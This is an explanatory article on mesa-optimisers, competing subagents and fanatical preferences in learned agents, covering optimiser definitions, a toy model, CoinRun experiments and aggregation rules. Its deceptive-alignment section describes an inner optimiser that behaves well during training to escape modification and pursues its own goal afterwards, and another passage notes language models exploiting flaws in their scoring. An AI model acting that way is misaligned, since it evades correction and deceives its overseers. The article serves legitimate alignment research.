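# Internal optimisers, competing subagents and fanatical behaviour in learned agents, and how to detect them

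## What inner optimisers, subagents and fanatical maximisers are

A learned agent is a system that acquired its way of choosing actions through training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots that operate software. Developers choose the score that training improves, but not the procedure the system learns for scoring well, and they often cannot tell afterwards what that procedure is. AI safety researchers have therefore asked what kinds of procedure training could produce. One candidate is an inner optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for plans or outputs that do well on some objective. Another is a set of subagents, parts that favour different outcomes and share control of the system's behaviour. Either might lead to fanatical behaviour, in which an agent sacrifices everything for one objective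 or gives up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. These terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday use, and they draw on ideas from machine learning and decision theory.

### Networks, policies and utilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a network that tells cats from dogs takes in a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 30,000 numbers and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. In between are layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a cost, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which at each step replaces every parameter θᵢ by θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the cost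 and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Hanada compares this to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The ball may settle in a dip that is not the lowest point.

This procedure accepts any parameters that lower the cost function. Hanada also shows that networks can reproduce any combination of logic gates, and so anything a computer program can do. A large enough network could therefore contain a procedure that searches through plans.

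A network that controls actions computes a policy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats this as an instance of maximising expected utility.

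A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would yield 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as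 their order, and much of the argument about fanaticism depends on those distances.

Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes something real in the chooser, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to represent preferences. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out both positions. The question matters in practice for learned agents, because a system can choose exactly as if it were maximising some utility function even though no such function exists inside it.

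### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" only for systems that search internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible parameters. So does a planning algorithm that compares possible routes by their length.

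A bottle cap is not an optimiser. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, and one could describe it as maximising the water retained, but nothing in it compares alternatives. Its designer did the searching. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan uses this example, which he credits to Abram Demski, to argue against a definition on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The cap meets that definition. A defender could reply that the cap should not count because it is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan therefore adds the example of his own liver, which has no such simple description. His bank balance would be far lower without it, yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances.

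The test also misses some systems that do optimise, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, a planner might have a standby device that would bring about the same result if the planner broke down. Removing the planner would then make no difference to the outcome, even though the planner does search.

Whether a system is an optimiser thus depends on its structure, so two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. How much structure is enough remains unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a later review of his own post, Filan knew of no definition that would let a person inspect a mechanism and decide whether it is an optimiser. The terms "search" and "explicitly represented" are much harder to apply to parameters produced by gradient descent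 than to a chess program that someone wrote.

### Base, inner and behavioural objectives

If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the score it uses to select among possible networks. The inner optimiser is the network. Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", because it is one level below the training process. Its inner objective (their "mesa-objective") is the criterion it uses to select among its own possible outputs or plans. No programmer writes this criterion. It is whatever objective the base optimiser happened to find that gave good results during training. Networks designed to plan already existed in 2019. TreeQN, one of the paper's examples, runs a tree search over its internal representation of future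 states. The worrying case is a network that learns to do something similar through training alone.

An agent's behavioural objective is the objective it appears to pursue, judged by its actions alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. By this definition, even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but an uninformative one that assigns 1 to doing what bottle caps do and 0 to anything else.

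In the paper's toy example, an agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, and the base objective rewards it for reaching a door. Training could produce an inner optimiser whose inner objective is to reach a door, or equally well one whose inner objective is to reach something red. Both objectives lead to the same actions in the training mazes, so the agent's behaviour there fits either one. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, they lead to different actions. An agent that searches for red things will go competently to the wrong place, because after training its actions depend on the inner objective and no longer on the base objective.

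An observer who sees this agent walk past the blue door learns something about its behavioural objective, but not whether the agent contains an inner optimiser. A network with a fixed tendency to move towards red could do the same in a simple maze without comparing routes.

### Subagents, and four kinds of agent

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that itself implements some optimisation process. They warn that the term does not mean a subsystem or subagent that emerges within the network. This is easy to forget because "inner optimiser" suggests a small agent inside a larger one.

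A subagent is a part of an agent that has its own ranking of outcomes and some influence on what the whole does. A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from two or more subagents, and its aggregation rule is whatever turns their rankings into one choice, for instance a vote, a veto or a weighted sum. None of this requires search. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe each subagent simply as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the possible next words of a text. The more likely an outcome is under Pᵢ, the more the subagent favours it, with log Pᵢ as its utility. The whole then follows a distribution proportional to the product of the Pᵢ, each raised to the power of its weight. No plan and no lookahead enters into the definition. (Their term "compositional agent" invites confusion: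 it refers to a member that does at least as well, by its own utility, under the combined distribution as under its own, and so to a part and not to the composite agent.)

Search and subagents can therefore occur separately or together. Take a robot that delivers parcels and has to keep its battery charged.

- It may have neither. The network has learned fixed reactions, such as turning left at a certain corner and heading for the socket when the charge is low. On a simple enough task, fixed rules can even be perfect; Hubinger and colleagues mention tic-tac-toe.
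- It may be an inner optimiser without subagents. The network predicts where several routes would lead, scores each by a single objective, say parcels delivered by evening, and takes the best.
- It may have subagents that do not search. One part of the network raises the score of moves towards the next address. Another raises the score of moves towards the socket, more strongly as the battery runs down. The robot makes the move with the highest total, and neither part looks ahead.
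- It may have several subagents that do search. One part plans for quick delivery, another plans for a full battery, and some rule decides which plan goes ahead.

Actual networks could fall between these. For example, a planner might work alongside a simple reflex that can veto its plans. It is harder to classify a single search whose one objective adds up deliveries and battery charge, because it may make exactly the same choices as two subagents under a weighted sum, even though it has no competing parts. It may then be impossible to tell from the choices how many subagents a network has, just as it may be impossible to tell whether it uses search.

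### Two senses of "fanatical"

In ordinary speech a fanatic is someone who would give up anything for a cause. Philosophers who write about risk use the word for a different trait, which concerns small probabilities. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, introduces it with a choice about how to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds speculative physics with a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. To remove the reliance on infinity, Wilkinson gives a definition in finite terms:

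For every probability ε > 0 and every finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a gamble that yields V with probability ε and 0 otherwise is better than getting v for certain.

V may depend on ε and v, so an agent that fits the definition need not accept every long shot, but for any probability above zero there is some finite prize at which it accepts. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit to value fits the definition, because any V greater than v/ε will do. An essay on utilitarianism.net, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, shows how quickly this leads to strange results. A devil offers a person with one year left to live ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. The next offer multiplies the years by ten again and the probability by 0.999 again. Each trade looks good, but after some 50,000 of them the chance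 of surviving the day is below 1 in 10²¹.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism as a claim about which option is morally better, but the same condition can also describe an agent's preferences, whether or not they are good. Expected utility theory alone does not imply fanaticism. As Wilkinson notes, utility may level off towards a ceiling as value grows, and then there may be no prize large enough to justify a gamble with a tiny chance of winning. Jake, a philosophy student, applied the definition to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that superintelligent systems will follow instrumental rationality and will therefore be fanatical. A commenter replied that such systems will either be fanatical or have bounded utility functions, which is the most the argument supports.

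In the everyday sense, an agent is a single-minded maximiser of some good if it will give up any amount of everything else for more of that good, however small the gain. The other goods may count for nothing, or they may count only to break ties, which makes the agent's preferences lexicographic. An ordinary utility function cannot represent lexicographic preferences, because they violate an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a unit of the favoured good to a warehouse full of everything else, and prefers the warehouse to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between the unit and nothing that the agent values exactly as much as the warehouse. A lexicographic agent prefers any chance of the unit to the warehouse, and prefers the warehouse to no chance at all, so no such gamble exists.

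Two examples show that an agent can have either trait without the other. Let x be the amount of one good and y the amount of everything else.

Give one agent the utility function x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. It will trade 1 unit of x and a million of y for 2 units of x and no y, because its utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It is as single-minded as an agent can be. Now offer it a choice between 1 unit of x for certain and a 1 per cent chance of any amount of x. The certain unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble always less than 0.01, so no finite prize is large enough, and Wilkinson's condition fails. (This agent would still stake all of y on a tiny chance of a little more x. From outside that could pass for fanaticism about small probabilities, but the reason is that y is worth nothing to it.)

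Another agent has the utility function x + y. Starting from 10 units of each, it refuses to give up 2 units of y for 1 more of x, because its total would fall from 20 to 19. It is not single-minded, since it will trade either good for enough of the other. But it would choose a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million units over 1 unit for certain, because the gamble has an expected utility of 2. However small the probability, it would accept the gamble if the prize were large enough. If x were available in millions of units and y only in tens, this agent would also give up all its y for x, and an observer who saw only that trade could easily mistake it for a single-minded agent.

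Neither definition of fanaticism refers to search or subagents. A network of fixed reactions might pass up every other good in favour of one, and so might a planner with a single objective or a composite agent in which one part has gained full control. We therefore need evidence on whether learned agents can behave fanatically, in either sense, and whether an observer could tell what inside them is responsible.

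## How training could produce an inner optimiser or several competing parts

Gradient descent can produce an inner optimiser if search improves performance during training and a series of small parameter changes can lead to one. Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions that make inner optimisers more or less likely. Their argument is theoretical because in 2019 they expected them mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed.

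### Diverse environments and a toy model

A robot that delivers parcels in one building can manage with a fixed reaction for every corner. If it delivers in a new building each day, no fixed set of reactions will be enough, but a route planner will still work. A search has to find a good action only for the current situation, whereas gradient descent has to find parameters that work in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained without a hand-coded search would have to learn something like one to play chess well.

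Their toy model makes the argument precise. It measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still in the running, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the number of bits that the base optimiser applies over the whole of training, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
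- x is the number of bits that the trained network applies through its own search whenever it meets a situation.
- f(x) is the number of bits that the base optimiser must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

After paying f(x), the base optimiser has P − f(x) bits left for tuning fixed reactions, and it has to spread them over N situations. The network can apply all x bits of its search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest:

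x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x))/N + x], where f(x) cannot exceed P.

One more bit of search uses up f′(x) bits of tuning, which would otherwise have been divided among N situations. If each further bit of search uses up more tuning than the one before, extra search is worthwhile until f′(x) reaches N, which is where the maximum lies.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. If, for example, P = 1000 and f(x) = x², then x* = N/2, as long as the budget allows it.

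| Situations (N) | Search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Share from search | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 bits | 97.5 bits | 102.5 bits | 5% | 100 bits |
| 50 | 25 bits | 7.5 bits | 32.5 bits | 77% | 20 bits |

Search hardly improves on tuned reactions with 10 situations, but it supplies most of the total with 50. If training were ten times as long (P = 10,000), the best amount of search for 50 situations would still be 25 bits, but its share of the total would drop to about 12%. With this cost function, the balance between search and tuned reactions depends on how diverse the environment is relative to the amount of training.

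The result depends on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If one reaction worked in many of them, training would not have to divide its effort by N. The result also assumes that f does not depend on N, which Hubinger and colleagues defend by arguing that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is applied. The shape of f matters too. If each bit of search required the same number of bits c, the best choice would be no search when N is below c and as much as possible when N is above it. If search instead did not work until the base optimiser had put an extra 100 bits into it, then with 10 situations fixed reactions would provide 100 bits and search 92.5. With 50 situations, search would still be better, providing 30.5 bits compared with 20 for fixed reactions. Finally, the model assumes that training finds the best division, and it sets no limit on the computation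 available to the network when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

### Compression, reachability and computing time

Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general path-finding algorithm takes fewer symbols to write than a list of every turn through a long maze. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if the network trained on only one. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every base optimiser to have some bias towards simplicity. This bias may come from an explicit penalty on the parameters, from the architecture, or from the network's limited size, which favours policies that fit more performance into the same space.

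A 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes how far this argument applies to modern deep learning. Standard networks perform a fixed amount of computation on each input, and their training does not strongly minimise description length, so search loses much of its advantage. The path-finder is short to write down, but it may need more steps than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

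Limits on computing time have the opposite effect to limits on length, because they favour reactions worked out during training over a search carried out afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimiser, though they call the idea speculative. Memory loosens the time limit, because a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, can spread a search over several steps and reuse intermediate results.

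Larger and more flexible networks can represent more algorithms, including searches, whereas a lookup table can never become an inner optimiser. But a network that can represent a search may still never learn one. Gradient descent changes the network in small steps, nearly all of which must improve the score. Half a tree search may not improve the score, in which case training has no path to a complete one. The extra 100 bits in the example above crudely represent this obstacle.

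A network that predicts what people will do may need to represent how they weigh plans, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse this machinery to make its own plans. Developers can make an inner optimiser less likely by restricting each system to a narrow task, or by writing the search themselves and having the network supply only the objective.

### Why the inner objective can be the wrong one

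Suppose training does produce a planner. Hubinger and colleagues describe how its objective relates to the base objective with two nested maximisations, on the assumption that the planner always finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's parameters, O_base is the base objective, O_mesa is the inner objective and π_θ is the policy the planner produces. Training scores only the policy, not the inner objective, so the score could not distinguish between the two objectives in the red-door mazes.

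An inner optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. This can happen in several ways. In proxy alignment, the inner objective correlates with the base objective during training. A cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor would clean well until it had the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. One that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner would clean well until it found the soil in a potted plant. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and uses something close to it. In suboptimality alignment, the inner optimiser has the wrong objective but behaves well in training because of a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which cleans because it wrongly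 believes that the dirt it picks up ceases to exist. This robot would stop cleaning if it learned that the dirt still existed.

Many objectives usually fit the training data, but only a few of them would still match the intended objective elsewhere, so the simplest one that fits is likely to be a proxy. Proxies also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the inference. Limits on computing time discourage search, but if a search arises anyway, they therefore favour one whose objective is a proxy that needs little computation.

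Training may fail to use evidence in the data about what the base objective is. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and that nothing else does. An agent that maximises button presses will act the same as one that maximises lamplight. The delay before the reward shows that the reward depends on the lamp, but both agents get the same score. Developers could look for situations in which each simpler objective would lead to different behaviour from the base objective, but if simplicity means length in bits, the number of possible simpler objectives grows exponentially with the length of the base objective.

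### Deceptive alignment

More varied training should expose many wrong objectives. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which it might not. An inner optimiser is deceptively aligned if its own objective differs from the base objective, but it acts on the base objective during training so that training will not modify it. They give three necessary conditions:

- The inner objective extends across parameter updates, so what happens after an update counts.
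- The inner optimiser can model the fact that training selects it by a base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because it can do something to remove the threat.

Their example is a grid with a corner A and a corner B. The base objective rewards reaching A, but the agent's inner objective is to reach B as often as possible over five episodes, of which only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the base optimiser changes the agent's objective to reaching A, and the agent reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. With only one episode after training, the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

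The example assumes that the agent knows all of these facts. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and they are unsure when training would favour an objective that extends beyond the next update. An agent could hardly discover by trial and error that modification will one day stop, so it would have to infer this or start with some expectation of it. Hubinger and colleagues worry because the situation could sustain itself. Once an agent gives the right outputs for instrumental reasons, its score hardly depends on its inner objective, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change.

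### CoinRun and later experiments

The best-known experiment on wrong goals tested for a simpler failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

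Langosco and colleagues found far fewer failures when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. Success rates can be misleading, because an agent that runs right will bump into many coins even if it ignores them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

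Fixed reactions could produce the same behaviour, as in the red-door mazes, so these results do not show an inner optimiser, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. One of their follow-up tests is evidence against a particular kind of search. The network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the end wall. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. An agent that searched for the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic has its own ranking of situations, but it has no influence on the moves once training is over, so it does not count as a subagent of the finished agent.

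*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct a wrong goal. If the coin lies elsewhere in only one level out of 10,000, a policy that ignores it still earns about 99.99% of the best possible average reward. The paper proves that training for the highest average reward can settle on such a policy whenever the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. It also proves that training is robust if it minimises the largest expected regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best reward available. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret in the exceptional levels, however rare they are. The guarantee covers agents that come close to this minimum, which a practical training method may not reach.

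Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts its goals in new environments. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put 96 of them through a second stage with its own goal object. They tested each agent on every pairing of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had not seen before. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Features learned in the first stage continued to attract agents after the second, even if the second goal did not have them.

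A simple model of how preferences change during training also predicted much of this behaviour. It had 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still worked for agents trained in two. All the experiments used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. Shape attracted these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The features an agent picks up on seem to depend on details of the set-up.

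Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions the related assumption that an agent trained with rewards will come to pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such an agent, because a reward acts on the network by changing its parameters and need not become something the agent seeks. In CoinRun, for example, the rewards reinforced whatever computation moved the character right. Turner later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning over a model of the environment. Both maze experiments and CoinRun used a method of this kind. The argument does not apply to an agent that plans by predicting its reward. Critics also contend that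 current language models do pursue reward, since they sometimes exploit flaws in their scoring. Turner's argument allows for inner optimisers but undermines any confident guess that their objective will be the reward.

### Whether an inner optimiser has to search

The CoinRun agent went competently to the wrong place, possibly without doing any search. Some researchers conclude that the 2019 definition is too narrow. Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A selection process tries out candidates, evaluates each one and outputs the best. A control process has only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller that can steer towards its target by applying formulas to its sensor readings, without comparing alternative flight paths. Hubinger and colleagues would not count such a missile as an optimiser, even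 if it kept a simple model of where the target was. A chess program is both kinds, because it controls a game by searching through moves.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski proposes widening the concept of an inner optimiser to cover any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective. On this view, a planner and an equally effective controller are equally dangerous because the consequences are the same. It is also hard to draw a line between search and other methods, since many methods fall between brute-force search and a lookup table. These include heuristic searches, methods such as binary search that exploit the structure of a problem, direct calculation, and decision trees.

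One argument for the narrow definition is that a planner with a wrong objective can find new ways to serve it in situations that training never covered, whereas it is less obvious why a network would memorise effective strategies for a goal that nobody trained it on. Demski replied that realistic controllers would compress their strategies rather than store them in a lookup table, and that compressed strategies can generalise wrongly to new situations. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the wider concept includes every highly competent policy and suggested using that name instead. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are wholly short-sighted, such as one that answers each question without regard to later effects, but had no settled definition of short-sightedness.

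Demski also considers a criterion between the two: whether the system represents its objective explicitly, perhaps separately from its knowledge of the world. A system could meet this criterion by direct calculation, without comparing candidates. Demski suggests that a system without such a representation might learn one harmful habit but would be unlikely to develop others that serve the same end. The choice of definition matters when looking inside a network, because a detector built to find search would miss a dangerous controller.

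### Pressures towards several parts

All of these definitions allow a system to have more than one objective. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that searching for the best action at every moment would take too much computation in a rich environment, so real systems rely mostly on learned habits and search only occasionally, for particular tasks. For example, a person can plan a trip from London to Edinburgh without having a single objective that governs their whole life. One reply to the post argued that any input–output behaviour can be redescribed as a search for the minimum of some function, so it is more useful to ask whether a system finds original strategies that its past actions would not have predicted. Even occasional planning may cause harm if some of the plans serve a harmful end. The post warns against picturing these local searches as optimisers in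 constant competition, since one system may use search for different purposes at different times.

Something else would have to cause actual subagents to form. In *Selection processes for subagents*, Kidd suggests five features of training that might favour them, but presents the list as rough thoughts.

One reason training could produce competing parts is parallel computation. An animal that meets a predator must fight or flee, and may not know which is better until it has seen how strong the predator is. If it has no time to plan after that, it does best to prepare both responses at once and then pick one. This favours separate parts only if time is short, the deciding fact arrives late and the two plans share little computation.

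Competing parts may also form when the training objective can be split into separate goals. Several small circuits, with a mechanism for switching between them, might approximate a complicated objective well enough. A small circuit fixes fewer parameters than a large one, so many more settings of the network's parameters contain it. Kidd therefore suspects that gradient descent is more likely to find a set of small circuits than the single large circuit they approximate.

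Predicting or imitating many people could have a similar effect. A network that has to predict how a group will settle a dispute might learn to represent each person's goals and simulate how they interact. If those representations began to shape the network's own decisions, it might act like a committee. Kidd doesn't say when they would begin to do so. That would be a large step, because a network can represent a person's goal without acting on it.

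Goals that vary during training might also produce separate parts. If an animal always needs food but meets predators only sometimes, adding a subsystem for hiding may be easier than rebuilding the one that finds food. A part that criticises or opposes another might also improve performance, as adversarial training methods do. The actor and critic in CoinRun aren't evidence for this, because programmers built them in. Kidd lists as an open question whether such a pair would emerge by itself.

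Kidd proposes an experiment on parallel computation. A network would receive most of the relevant information at the start and have to store an intermediate result in its second-to-last layer. Only the last layer would then receive a random variable that determines which policy is best. If the training pressure is strong, the earlier layers should prepare a separate policy for each value of the variable, and the last layer should choose among them. Kidd concedes that the set-up is somewhat artificial. Success would show only that the network had separate modules. They would have to rank outcomes to count as subagents, and a module could prepare an action without doing so.

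The other proposed experiment, on separable goals, would test whether networks become more modular with depth when several small circuits can approximate the task. A commenter suggested finding the median of two equally large groups of numbers, a task whose separability the experimenter can adjust. If the groups lie far apart, the network needs only the largest number of the lower group and the smallest of the upper one, and the median is halfway between them. As the groups move closer together, the network has to make more comparisons across them.

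The post reports no results from either experiment and describes no experiments for the other three pressures. Brown and Young's mazes offer indirect evidence about varying goals, since agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second. But a single scoring function that adds up old and new preferences could produce the same choices, and one score per object predicted most of what the agents did. When the two stages' goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An existing preference can therefore limit how strongly a new one develops, which makes it less likely that each new goal simply adds a separate part to the agent.

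Conflicting preferences might not require separate subagents. Another commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that no one can hold a complete future state of the world in mind. People attend to one aspect at a time, and the same future can seem attractive or repellent depending on which aspect they consider. A network with similar limits could behave as though it had several subagents even if training had built only one system for evaluating outcomes.

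## How competing parts produce one choice

The subagents of a composite agent may favour different outcomes, but the agent can do only one thing at a time. The aggregation rule determines which action it takes. The agent's observable behaviour depends on this rule as much as on the subagents, and under some rules its choices show no sign of conflict.

### Vetoes

Under a veto rule, the whole makes a change only if every part agrees to it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give the example of two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

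| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza at a time and get a few chances to swap it for a randomly chosen one. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. They will swap cheese for any other pizza, any other pizza for sausage, and mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. David also won't give up anchovy for pepperoni, and John won't give up pepperoni for anchovy.

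No single utility function fits these choices. If either mushroom or anchovy had a higher utility, the pair would swap the other for it. They make neither swap, so the two utilities would have to be equal. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utilities too, yet the pair always swaps mushroom for pepperoni. Their joint preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that some options are unranked against each other without being equally good.

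An observer would see an agent that tends to keep what it has and whose final choice depends on the order of the offers. If the pair starts with cheese, it ends up with whichever of anchovy and pepperoni it is offered first. Nobody can exploit the pair through a series of swaps that leads back to where it started, because every swap it accepts is an improvement for both members.

In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that a veto committee can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member gets one axis, and the options are placed so that one is higher than another on every axis exactly when the agent as a whole prefers it. The smallest number of axes that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza preferences have order dimension 2, because David's and John's rankings together are enough, while a single axis would rank anchovy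 against mushroom. If an agent wants as many as possible of three toppings but will never give up one topping for another, its preferences over the eight possible pizzas have order dimension 3. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite.

Order dimension is the smallest number of subagents that could produce the preferences, which may differ from the number the agent has. A third person who ranked anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni could join David and John without changing any of their joint choices. A single procedure with a stored list of acceptable swaps would also make the same choices, so the result does not show that an agent with incomplete preferences has any parts.

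Wentworth uses the same idea to explain choices that depend on an agent's history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences no longer look contradictory if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states. The traveller can never swap one for the other, and so has no preference between them. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, in which the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders. The traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market never chooses between distributions.

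### Weighted sums

A weighted sum allows a large gain for one part to outweigh a small loss for another. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, no other rule is possible. Suppose each part ranks gambles by expected utility, with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, and the whole also ranks gambles by expected utility, with utility function U. Suppose too that the whole is indifferent between two gambles whenever every part is. Then there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

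U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

If the whole also prefers any gamble that at least one part prefers and no part opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The theorem assumes that the whole maximises expected utility, so it cannot show that a group of parts will come to do so. David and John's veto committee does not maximise expected utility. If they used a weighted sum instead, any choice of weights would settle their deadlocks. With equal weights, mushroom scores 1.5, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 2.5. Anchovy ranks above pepperoni if David has more than two-thirds of the weight, and below mushroom if he has less than one-third. In each case, the pair would look like a single maximiser with an ordinary utility function, and an observer could not tell that there were two parts.

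Harsanyi also assumes that all the parts agree on the probabilities. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish dropped this assumption in 1989. They considered two Bayesian agents who have different probabilities for the states of the world and different utilities for prizes, but who agree in preferring some prize to another. They required a compromise between the agents to prefer whatever both prefer, and to be Bayesian itself, with one set of probabilities and one utility function that does not vary with the state of the world. They showed that only the preferences of one agent or the other meet these conditions.

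Simple averaging can make the parcel robot choose an option that both of its parts reject. Suppose the robot can wait or try a lift. If the lift works, the robot delivers its parcel but drains its battery. If the lift is broken, the robot ends up beside a socket with a full battery and an undelivered parcel. One part cares only about the parcel and gives the lift a 0.8 probability of working. The other cares only about the battery and gives it 0.2. Each assigns utility 1 to the outcome it wants, 0 to the other and 0.6 to waiting. Both parts expect 0.8 from trying the lift, so both prefer it to waiting. But if their probabilities and utilities are averaged separately, trying the lift has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot waits.

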